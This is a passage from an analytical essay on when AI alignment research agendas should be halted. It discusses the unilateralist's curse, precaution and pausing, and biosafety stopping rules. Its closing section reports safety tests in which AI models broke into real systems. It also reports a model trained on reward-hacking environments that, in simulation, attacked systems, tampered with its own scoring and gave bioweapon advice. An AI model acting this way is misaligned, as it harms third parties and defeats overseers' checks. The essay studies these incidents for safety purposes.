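Conjecture's remaining reason is that one group can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this a precise form. It considers several people who all want to promote the common good, each of whom can take some action whatever the others think. Each honestly estimates the action's value. Even if nearly all of them judge it harmful, it will happen if one judges it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The paper calls the resulting excess of harmful actions the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. It took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

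In the model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* groups estimates it with a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, a harmful action goes ahead with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. Suppose that publishing a certain training method has a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of about 16%. If ten groups have the method and judge it independently, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. There is therefore about an 82% chance that at least one publishes, even though none of the groups is selfish or biased.

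If the groups pool their information, the risk almost disappears. The errors in their ten estimates mostly cancel out, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A rule that at least six of the ten must approve works nearly as well. But both methods are much less effective if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the probability of publication under several rules, first with independent errors and then with half the variance of each group's error coming from a shared source, such as a mistaken but influential paper.

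| Rule for publishing | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group has an estimate above 0 | 82% | 54% |
| Any one group has an estimate above 1.5 | 6% | 4% |
| At least six groups have estimates above 0 | 0.2% | 8% |
| The average estimate is above 0 | 0.08% | 9% |

When groups share errors, it is less likely that one of them will be unusually optimistic, but their agreement is also less reassuring. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and often apply to the same funders, so the right-hand column is probably closer to their situation. In the Castle Bravo test that Nielsen describes, the designers would presumably have voted to approve the bomb, because they shared a mistake about lithium.

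Money and prestige can push everyone's errors in the same direction. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats such bias as a separate problem, since even a single optimistic group may well go ahead with something harmful. If all ten groups in the example overestimated the value by 0.5, averaging their independent estimates would still leave a 6% chance of publication.

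A group can also protect against the curse without consulting anyone, by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before it acts. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the highest bidder has often overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best cutoff when the true values of possible projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten groups.

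These cutoffs are easier to interpret as levels of confidence. If only one group can act, it should go ahead when its own evidence suggests the project is more likely to be good than bad. If two groups could each act alone, a group at the cutoff would be about 65% sure that the project was good. With four groups it would be 76% sure, and with ten, 86%. So Conjecture is right that the power to act alone calls for a higher standard, but in this model a convincing case is enough to justify going ahead.

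*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why careful groups would raise their standards. A group's decision to publish matters only if no other group publishes, and in that case the others' silence is evidence that they think publication is harmful. In one of the post's examples, 15 scientists each have an impression of a paper that is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression should then publish with a probability of only about 15%. If good and harmful papers are equally common, the post's formulas imply that a harmful paper would still be published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each scientist followed their own impression. Talking to each other would help much more than raising their own standards, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

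### Difficulties with asking the others

Groups that could act alone often can't consult one another safely. Ten groups can't discuss whether to publish a method without describing it, and describing it may cause the harm they want to avoid. They also may not know who else has made the discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think others may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

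It is also unclear who should vote. If only people who are able to take an action can vote on it, the vote excludes those who never learned how because they thought it harmful. For example, a vote among the companies that train the most powerful AI models would exclude researchers who refused to work for them because they considered the training too dangerous.

Sometimes a group doesn't need to ask, because institutions will catch its mistakes. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three. Since rare disasters leave little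 data, people have to rely on theory and reach very different estimates. In the example of the ten groups, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 would raise the probability that at least one group publishes from 82% to 97.5%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects instead that many people in history did a great deal of good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse happened to offset it. Neither reply shows that too many AI researchers act alone today. But a commenter's advice to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" avoids much of the conflict.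 If researchers form their opinions independently, they make fewer of the same mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right.

### Objections to a high standard

One natural objection to Conjecture's standard is that no agenda could meet it. We can use the model to estimate how often such a standard could block good projects. A group with an estimate of 3 would be about 98% sure that a project was good. If all ten groups waited for an estimate that high, the harmful project in the example would almost never go ahead. But a good project with a true value of +1 would go ahead only about 21% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the cutoff is 1.5.

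Requiring overwhelming evidence could still be worthwhile if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, which the model doesn't allow for. In that case, a team may be able to meet the standard one step at a time. It might have overwhelming evidence that a first experiment on a small AI model in a closed laboratory is harmless, even if its argument that later experiments are safe is only plausible.

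Stopping research also has risks, yet critics can often call for a stop without having to prove anything. People make the same complaint about the precautionary principle of guarding against serious dangers before the evidence is certain. The complaint is fair, and critics should have to say what will happen to the safety problem if the agenda ends and who else is working on it. No critic should have a veto, because the curse also works in reverse. If each of ten independent reviewers could block a project whose true value was +1, it would survive only 18% of the time. However, continuing carries a risk that stopping usually doesn't, because a team can usually restart a suspended project but can't take back a published method. This difference matters less if dangerous AI is close, because the team may never make up for a lost year.

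Critics' predictions of harm can be as hard to check as proposers' promises of safety, because nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without a particular paper. But both sides can make predictions about the first step on the route to harm. In the philosophy example, the critic might predict that the training will raise a model's score on machine-learning research tasks by at least five points, and the team might predict a rise of less than one. Each side has reason to give the other's claims less weight if the other can't name any result that would count against them.

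### What a convincing plan contains

A general promise to be careful with dual-use findings won't persuade a sceptic, because it doesn't specify what could go wrong. The philosophy team should name the harm, which is that a company might use the team's training method to automate machine-learning research. It should also list the ways the company could get the method. The team might publish too much detail, a staff member might take the method to a new job, or the company might work it out by studying a model the team had released.

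Each route to harm needs its own barrier. For example, the team could publish its test results without the method, limit the full details to a few people, and keep the trained model on its own computers. Even good barriers leave a considerable risk when there are several routes. If each of three barriers has a 90% chance of holding, and they fail independently, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. For that chance to reach 90%, each barrier would have to be about 96.5% reliable. A second barrier on the same route can help a great deal. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, and the same mistake can't defeat both, they will both fail only 1% of the time.

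The team also needs evidence that the barriers work. It could give a skilled programmer everything it intends to publish and two weeks to reconstruct the method. If the programmer succeeds, the team learns that the barrier is useless before anyone has exploited it. Engineers must likewise support their claims with evidence when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

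People outside the team should criticise the plan before the work begins. At least some of them should come from outside the team's circle, since its friends are likely to share its mistakes. The discussion should be public unless the idea itself is dangerous. If the team publishes the objections along with its answers, readers can see which objections it has failed to answer.

Finally, the team should write a policy for dangerous findings and register it with someone outside the team before the first experiment. The policy should specify who may learn of such a finding, who decides whether to release it, and how long everyone must wait for the decision. For example, if a model's score on machine-learning research tasks rises by more than three points, only four named people may see the method until a panel of outsiders has decided who else should have it. Once the team has an exciting result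 it wants to publish, it would find it easy to persuade itself that the three-point limit was too strict, but because the policy is already registered, it would also have to persuade the panel.

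## Whether unavoidable harm is reason enough to drop an agenda

Even if critics show that an agenda would do serious harm, and nobody has a convincing plan for avoiding it, supporters can still reject premise (3), the moral claim that nobody should pursue such an agenda. They might instead weigh the harm against the benefit, take precautions only under certain conditions, or drop the agenda only if a less harmful one would do the same job.

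### A veto on serious harm

Taken literally, premise (3) means that serious unavoidable harm is reason enough to drop an agenda, whatever its benefits. The best argument for this rule starts from what researchers owe the people they put at risk. A team that brings dangerous AI forward by three months imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill one patient to get organs for five others, even though more people would live. Perhaps researchers likewise may not endanger everyone for a larger benefit.

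A veto on agendas with serious, unavoidable harms is also harder to manipulate than a rule that lets researchers continue whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Researchers can usually satisfy that rule by finding a generous estimate of the benefit, whereas a veto lets them argue only about whether the harm is serious or unavoidable.

The comparison with the surgeon is weaker than it looks, because the same people face both the danger from the agenda and the danger from dropping it. An agenda that hastens AI but makes it less likely to kill everyone is more like an operation with a 5% chance of killing a patient who has a 50% chance of dying without it. We allow such operations if the patient consents. Nobody has asked humanity to consent to the agenda or to leaving the alignment problem unsolved, so the lack of consent is an objection to both.

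A veto is also hard to apply to risks. Almost any research has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so anyone who favours a veto has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is a 1% chance of serious harm, an agenda with a 1.1% chance must stop, however large its benefit. Yet ten agendas with a 0.9% chance each may all continue, though their combined chance of causing serious harm is nearly 9%.

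### Weighing harm against benefit

Many people would rather weigh an agenda's harms against its benefits than treat unavoidable harm as a veto, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 20%, and an agenda would reduce it by three percentage points through better techniques but increase it by one point by hastening AI. With 8 billion people alive, that one point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a veto would stop the agenda. But stopping it leaves the risk at 20% instead of 18%, which means 160 million more expected deaths than if it continued. Someone who cares about the people at risk, and not only about who causes their deaths, has a strong reason to continue.

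Nobody can measure these percentages, so it helps to have a simpler comparison. The following model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose researchers have *T* years to work on alignment before dangerous AI arrives. A project speeds up all their work by a fraction *a*, but brings the deadline forward by *d* years. Without the project, they do *T* years' worth of work. With it, they work for *T* − *d* years at 1 + *a* times the old speed, so they do (1 + *a*)(*T* − *d*) years' worth. They get more done with the project only if

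*d* < *aT*/(1 + *a*).

If they have five years and the project makes them 10% faster, the limit is 0.5/1.1 years, or about 5.5 months. If they have two years, it is about 2.2 months. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Time left | 5% faster | 10% faster | 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 5 years | 2.9 months | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| 10 years | 5.7 months | 10.9 months | 24 months |

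The same project becomes harder to justify as the deadline approaches, because researchers have less time to benefit from it. If the project takes *s* years to produce anything, they have even less, and the limit on lost time falls to *a*(*T* − *s*)/(1 + *a*). For a project that needs two years to deliver a 10% speed-up, the limit is 3.3 months when five years remain and zero when two remain.

A project might instead speed up AI development by a constant fraction *b*. The deadline then moves from *T* to *T*/(1 + *b*), and researchers get more done exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, however much time is left. This is the simplest form of differential progress.

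The model leaves out people whose work the project doesn't speed up. Suppose the project makes alignment researchers 10% faster but shortens the time available from five years to four years and nine months. The researchers still get about 2.7 months' worth of extra work done. Diplomats negotiating a treaty on AI lose three months and gain nothing, since a better interpretability tool won't help parliaments ratify a treaty sooner. Anyone who thinks survival depends mainly on work like the diplomats' should accept a much smaller loss of time than the formula allows.

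More alignment work may also not be enough to solve the problem. If the problem needs 5.2 years of work and researchers have five, a small speed-up could decide the outcome. If it needs 40 years, the same speed-up makes almost no difference, and the lost months matter more because people could have used them to arrange a longer delay.

Finally, the model treats every month as equally useful. Christiano thought the late months were worth more, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the same idea among the arguments people give against slowing down. If a project makes every stage of AI development arrive three months early, researchers lose three months with today's weak systems but keep all their time with the strong ones. They lose much more if the project shortens the last stage.

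### Precaution under stated conditions

People who distrust such estimates often turn to the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. One motive for the principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered damage they could have avoided. Stronger versions require anyone who creates a potential risk to prove that it is acceptable.

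In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle gives no direction. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids every option. For example, researchers who continue an alignment agenda may hasten dangerous AI. If they stop, a company may deploy dangerous AI without a technique that would have made it safe. If they move to another agenda, they may hasten AI by a different route.

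Premise (3) avoids this paralysis because it restricts only the pursuit of agendas, so researchers can always comply by stopping. But it leaves out the harm that stopping may cause. Anyone who defends this omission has to argue that doing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, which returns us to the surgeon example.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually far too cautious, since someone who followed it strictly would hardly ever cross a road. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner thought it reasonable when decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the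 options maximin rejects have possible outcomes they could not accept.

He also required the outcomes to be realistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers have set similar requirements, including one called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without a limit like this, the principle would forbid every precaution, since one can always imagine the precaution itself leading to disaster.

The biologists who gave up work on mirror life came fairly close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. They couldn't put a reliable probability on mass extinction, they feared an outcome nobody could accept, and by stopping they gave up some interesting science but kept a tolerable world. Alignment researchers usually can't guarantee a tolerable outcome by stopping. If companies continue building more powerful systems, the worst case is that AI kills everyone, whether or not the researchers stop, so maximin gives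 no reason to choose either option. Gardiner's principle is therefore much better suited to deciding whether the world should build dangerous AI than whether one team should drop an agenda. It may still apply to a particular experiment, such as training a model to copy itself across computers, if the team could learn nearly as much in a safer way.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single principle captures our intuitions about precaution. It instead offers several practices from navigation, which can't be ranked as stronger or weaker versions of one rule. This seems a reasonable way to think about research too. A team might keep a model on an isolated machine, start with a small model, or wait for a second opinion, and none of these is a weaker form of dropping the agenda.

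Another possibility is to give bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity-aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) does. A risk-avoidant person can know all the probabilities and still give worse outcomes more weight than an expected-value calculation would.

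Suppose an agenda has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so someone who maximizes expected value should continue. A risk-averse person might instead start from the worst outcome, −20, and add the possible improvement of 30 units multiplied by the square of its probability. This gives −20 + 0.64 × 30 = −0.8, so they should stop. But if stopping also carries a risk of disaster, they have to apply the same formula to stopping, and may find that continuing is the more cautious choice.

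Precaution can also fail when people apply it to one decision at a time. If a funder rejects twenty agendas because each has a small chance of causing a disaster, each rejection may look prudent, but together they could leave the world with no way to align AI.

### Whether a less harmful agenda would do as much

A critic of the 2026 proposals to train AI systems in philosophy and strategy argued that such training took unnecessary risks when other work looked equally promising, but did not claim to know that it would do more harm than good. The alternatives included finding ways to stop models from recognising that they are being tested, and studying midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its final tuning. The critic thought these might help people hand over safety research to AI just as much, with less danger of speeding up AI in general.

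This test is attractive because it does not require knowing how much a month of AI progress is worth. If two agendas would each reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three points, but one's side effects would add a point and the other's a fifth of a point, the less harmful one is better on any sensible view. A veto would end both agendas if a fifth of a point still counts as serious harm.

The test is less useful when the alternative is less harmful but also less promising. If the alternative reduces the risk by two points and adds a tenth of a point back, its net benefit is 1.9 points, against two for the harmful agenda. Because the alternative doesn't promise as much, the harmful agenda can continue under the test, but few people would trust the estimates enough to tell 1.9 from two. The test also doesn't rule out an agenda that is the only one of its kind, even if its harm is three times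 its benefit. It therefore works best alongside the weighing of harms and benefits, as a reason to look for substitutes before arguing about how much harm is tolerable.

Alternatives are often less convenient than they look. A philosopher who is good at conceptual questions may be poor at running experiments, and a promising alternative becomes less useful once two hundred people have moved to it. Alternatives can also have side effects. The critic concedes that teaching models not to cheat on their training tasks might make them easier to use for capabilities research. Even so, it seems fair to ask supporters of a risky agenda which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

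### The climb to Armageddon

If every safety measure makes AI more dangerous in the end, there are no less harmful alternatives to find. The argument about the doomed rock climber, which Cappelen and colleagues published in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, comes close to this conclusion. Its AI version has four premises:

1. Certain failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
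2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

Therefore, we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time and locks don't help create more powerful burglars.

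The argument is valid, and uncertainty about details doesn't weaken it much, since it concerns only what we expect on average. But it depends on how bad a failure can get. If AI soon becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, a later failure can hardly be worse, unless AI might enslave and torture people instead, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest. Someone who believes that the next generation of systems could cause extinction therefore has good reason to delay the failure and gain more years of life.

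Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because AI grows more powerful during the longer wait for the next one. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% in the first year. If it stays at 10%, failure within fifty years is more than 99% likely. If it halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. But expected damage also depends on how bad a failure would be. If that severity triples every year while the probability halves, the expected damage still grows.

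Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can win this race. First, safety measures pass through bottlenecks, such as human regulators and physical off-switches, which can never be perfectly reliable. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. They call this the perfection barrier and compare it to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Third, if people use AI to improve safety, the balance between protective and destructive abilities will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe.

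These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they are far from conclusive. Safety measures don't have to be perfect if people stop making AI more powerful at some point. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves later examined four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve AI reaching a plateau. During a plateau, safety researchers would have time to catch up, and a late failure would be no worse than an early one.

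Supporters of mitigation accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks as prevention and is often harder. Throwing a stone into a pond is easy, but cancelling the ripples takes great precision, and some harms, such as deaths, cannot be reversed at all. Mitigation may also delay the first failure or make its timing less predictable, and either can increase the expected damage. If damage grows as the square of the time in years, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely in year two or year eight has the same average date but does 34 units on average.

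They concede that some mitigation could be worthwhile. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. A method for shutting down a misbehaving AI system might be similar, so the argument isn't a reason to reject safety measures as a group, and someone has to examine each one.

The remaining reply, holism, is that what people learn from the first failure, or gain before it, also matters. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, and that nobody can predict whether the benefits of AI would outweigh a final catastrophe. The first answer seems too quick, because a climber who has learnt from a fall may climb differently next time. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad enough failure would end climbing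 forever.

In Cappelen and colleagues' best example for holism, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first disaster is the destruction of the town, which kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is obviously right, so the size of the first disaster can be a bad guide to the overall outcome. They say that holists reject the comparison premise, but this example seems to count against "getting worse" instead. They reply that a final AI catastrophe is not certain, and that safe-looking AI could attract money and bring such a catastrophe closer, much as Nielsen argues RLHF did.

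A LessWrong reader noticed a more basic gap: Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked pausing, the safety measure many people most want. Pausing is like stopping the climber at four feet and helping her down, so that she won't fall from forty. Their argument is therefore strongest against measures that make AI safe enough to keep developing, and gives no reason to oppose measures that stop development.

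### Stopping all safety research

Some people think most or all AI safety research should stop now. One LessWrong post argued that today's AI systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures would leave only those too subtle for people to understand. It also argued that AI companies get useful research for free. The author wanted safety researchers to stop, or to keep their work in-house under strict security, so that capabilities would advance more slowly and the public would see what was going wrong.

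Critics answered, much as Christiano had, that safety researchers are too small a part of the field to speed it up much. They estimated that more than ten times as many people work on improving AI capabilities, so equally talented safety researchers would speed up capabilities by less than 10% even if they all switched to capabilities work. But if they stopped working, nearly all safety progress would stop. In terms of the deadline model, the world would gain at most a few months, and almost no alignment work would get done in that time.

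This is a good reply to the claim that safety research is harmful on average, but it doesn't cover the rare finding that speeds up the whole field. Researchers could accept the calculation and still stop a few unusually dangerous agendas.

Another reply was that engineers generally learn to solve hard problems by solving easier ones first, so work on today's chatbots may lead to methods for controlling superintelligence. Someone objected that such progress isn't enough unless it advances safety more than capabilities. Others pointed out that the proposal was aimed at research on current models, such as interpretability and jailbreak prevention. Theoretical work on problems that will appear only in much stronger systems gives companies little they can sell.

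*When is AI safety research harmful* adds that the answer depends on how safety fails. If failures are continuous, so that slightly better research makes AI slightly less harmful, more research is better. If they are discrete, so that a method either works or doesn't, partial progress may only persuade a company to deploy a system that will still fail. According to the same post, empirical research is likely to have a smaller counterfactual impact than highly theoretical research, which others probably wouldn't do.

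Some opponents of technical research would rather redirect it than abolish it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One commenter on the proposal to stop everything cited MIRI, which had turned from technical research to advocacy. But MIRI's leaders thought the technical work was unlikely to succeed in time, which doesn't imply it did harm. Their view gives researchers who share it a reason to change jobs, but a veto would require other people to stop too.

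All these proposals are much less attractive if capabilities research continues. Dropping one agenda delays dangerous AI only by as much as the agenda would have sped it up, and companies still reach it soon afterwards. Some critics of stopping also worry that developers who can't make their models reliable will try harder to make them more capable. But stopping could also slow capabilities research, because unreliable models sell badly.

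### What restraint would require

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers what it would take to slow AI development in an essay published after his one on automating alignment research. He distinguishes restraint by one actor from collective restraint. A company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race and fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. An alignment team could drop a harmful agenda for the same reasons, even if others would cause the harm anyway. These are the most plausible motives for a veto, but dropping out does not make the remaining competitors less dangerous.

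Carlsmith is more hopeful about collective restraint than people who regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is probably not worth it even if you would like to rule the world. Both countries could therefore be willing to hold back as long as each expects the other to. This fails if either country doesn't believe in the risk.

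Carlsmith thinks a government could require companies within its country to prove to a neutral regulator that each new step is safe, as it already does for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Agreements between rival countries are much harder. Governments can monitor advanced chips, because a handful of companies make them and their owners put them in large data centres that use a lot of power. They can't easily monitor people looking for better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in about 27 months (log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings), and one with a hundredth could catch up in about 53 months. Progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI systems do the research.

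Any agreement would also need a way to approve further development once it became safe. To judge safety, an international inspector would have to see the developer's secrets, and the developer's government would suspect the inspector of passing them to a rival. Carlsmith also worries that the power to enforce restraint could end up in too few hands, or that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian countries. He concludes that restraint may be feasible for a few years but would be very difficult for decades.

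Delay does harm even if everyone cooperates, because people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might cure. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and humanity's risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. The reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay is therefore somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He expects this reduction to be easy to achieve for the first few years, while there are still simple things to learn about alignment.

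That expectation depends on somebody doing alignment research during the delay. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, would use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancing intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks most pauses could last. If he is right, stopping all safety research would waste most of the delay.

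A pause would nevertheless make some side effects of alignment research more serious. When governments limit chips, better algorithms become the main way for a secret project to make progress. Suppose alignment researchers find a method that halves the computing power needed to train a dangerous system, and the method leaks. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then catch up in about 19 months instead of 27. An agenda that would speed up an open race by only a few weeks could therefore shorten a pause by eight months.

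## Stopping conditions written in advance

Kees and Janus promised to abandon cyborgism if the risks became too great, but they didn't say what would count as too great or who would decide. Biologists and AI companies have written more specific rules, and by the end of 2026 people had applied some of them in real emergencies.

### Rules for dangerous biology

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Supporters said the experiments would help people prepare for pandemics, so the dispute resembled the one about alignment agendas. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for funding research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that could spread widely and cause severe disease in humans,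 and that people have made more virulent or transmissible.

The department's reviewers had to apply eight criteria. Independent experts had to find the project scientifically sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The benefits to society had to justify the risks. There had to be no safer, feasible way to answer the same question equally well. The researchers and their institution had to show that they could work safely and respond to accidents, and they had to plan to communicate the results responsibly. The funding had to allow continued government oversight, and the project had to be ethically justifiable.

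These criteria weigh harms against benefits and require a search for less harmful alternatives. No risk automatically rules out a project, so one with a serious and unavoidable risk could pass. Whether a project meets the requirement about alternatives also depends on how researchers phrase the question. A dangerous experiment may be the only way to learn whether a particular virus can acquire a particular ability, but there are many safer ways to learn how to prepare for the next influenza pandemic. A reviewer who accepts the narrow question is therefore close to approving the experiment, because there may be no safer way to answer it.

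The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the framework's first five years, partly because reviewers saw only the projects that the funding agency referred. In May 2024 the White House science office published a broader policy that covered every federal funder and made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, leaving the suspension with no fixed end.

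One grant's stopping rule shows how much can depend on measurement. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, continue a project on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and notify NIH if any of its hybrid viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly. EcoHealth replied that the result was in its 2018 annual report, and that the figures measured viral genetic material rather than live virus. The rule set a clear number, but people could still disagree about what it referred to. The researchers who measured the growth also had the most to lose from stopping.

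In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* for a much stricter rule, that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They applied this even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, and asked funders to say that they would not support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. The harm looks inseparable from at least one benefit. Mirror bacteria could be useful in industry because ordinary viruses would not infect them, but resistance to natural enemies would also make them so hard to stop.

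The scientists thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so little would be lost by stopping early. They did not ask people to stop making mirror-image molecules for medicines. A mirror ribosome (the machinery cells use to make proteins) is one of the harder cases, because it would help chemists produce such medicines but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before building one. The rule also does not specify who should judge whether new evidence is compelling.

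### Safety tests that broke into real systems

To learn which safeguards their models need, AI companies test whether the models can break into computer systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The safety work caused this harm directly, rather than through a publication, a product or a competitor. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic had removed the cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure the models' full abilities.

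In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also said that the work it had paused included training in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts.

| Activity | Position on 31 August | Terms for restarting |
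|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed | Testers follow new practices, including isolation checks, stated limits and live monitoring |
| Anthropic's own cyber tests | Resumed after a brief pause | A live detector blocks escape attempts, and high-risk tests have stronger isolation |
| Most RL training | Resumed after the higher-risk environments had been paused for several weeks | A similar detector runs in the higher-risk environments |
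| Some high-risk RL environments | Still paused | A person reviews them, or Anthropic installs an updated detector |

Most of this harm was avoidable. Testers can usually measure a model's hacking ability without giving it internet access, so Anthropic had good reason to suspend and repair the tests rather than drop them. A separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute is a harder case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic says some tests need this access, and preventing harm in those tests was still an unsolved problem. Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits.

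Anthropic also paused because it suspected that its training had contributed to the incidents. A model can learn to cheat if an environment rewards cheating, or if the task is impossible to complete honestly. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The trained model is the kind of model organism critics worry about, but another language model simulated the results of all its actions, so its attacks reached nothing real. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish how much this contributed to the real incidents.

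The company had already made a more orderly stop in April, when it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because new environments were arriving faster than its staff could check them. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. During the freeze it found problems in over 10% of the environments. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

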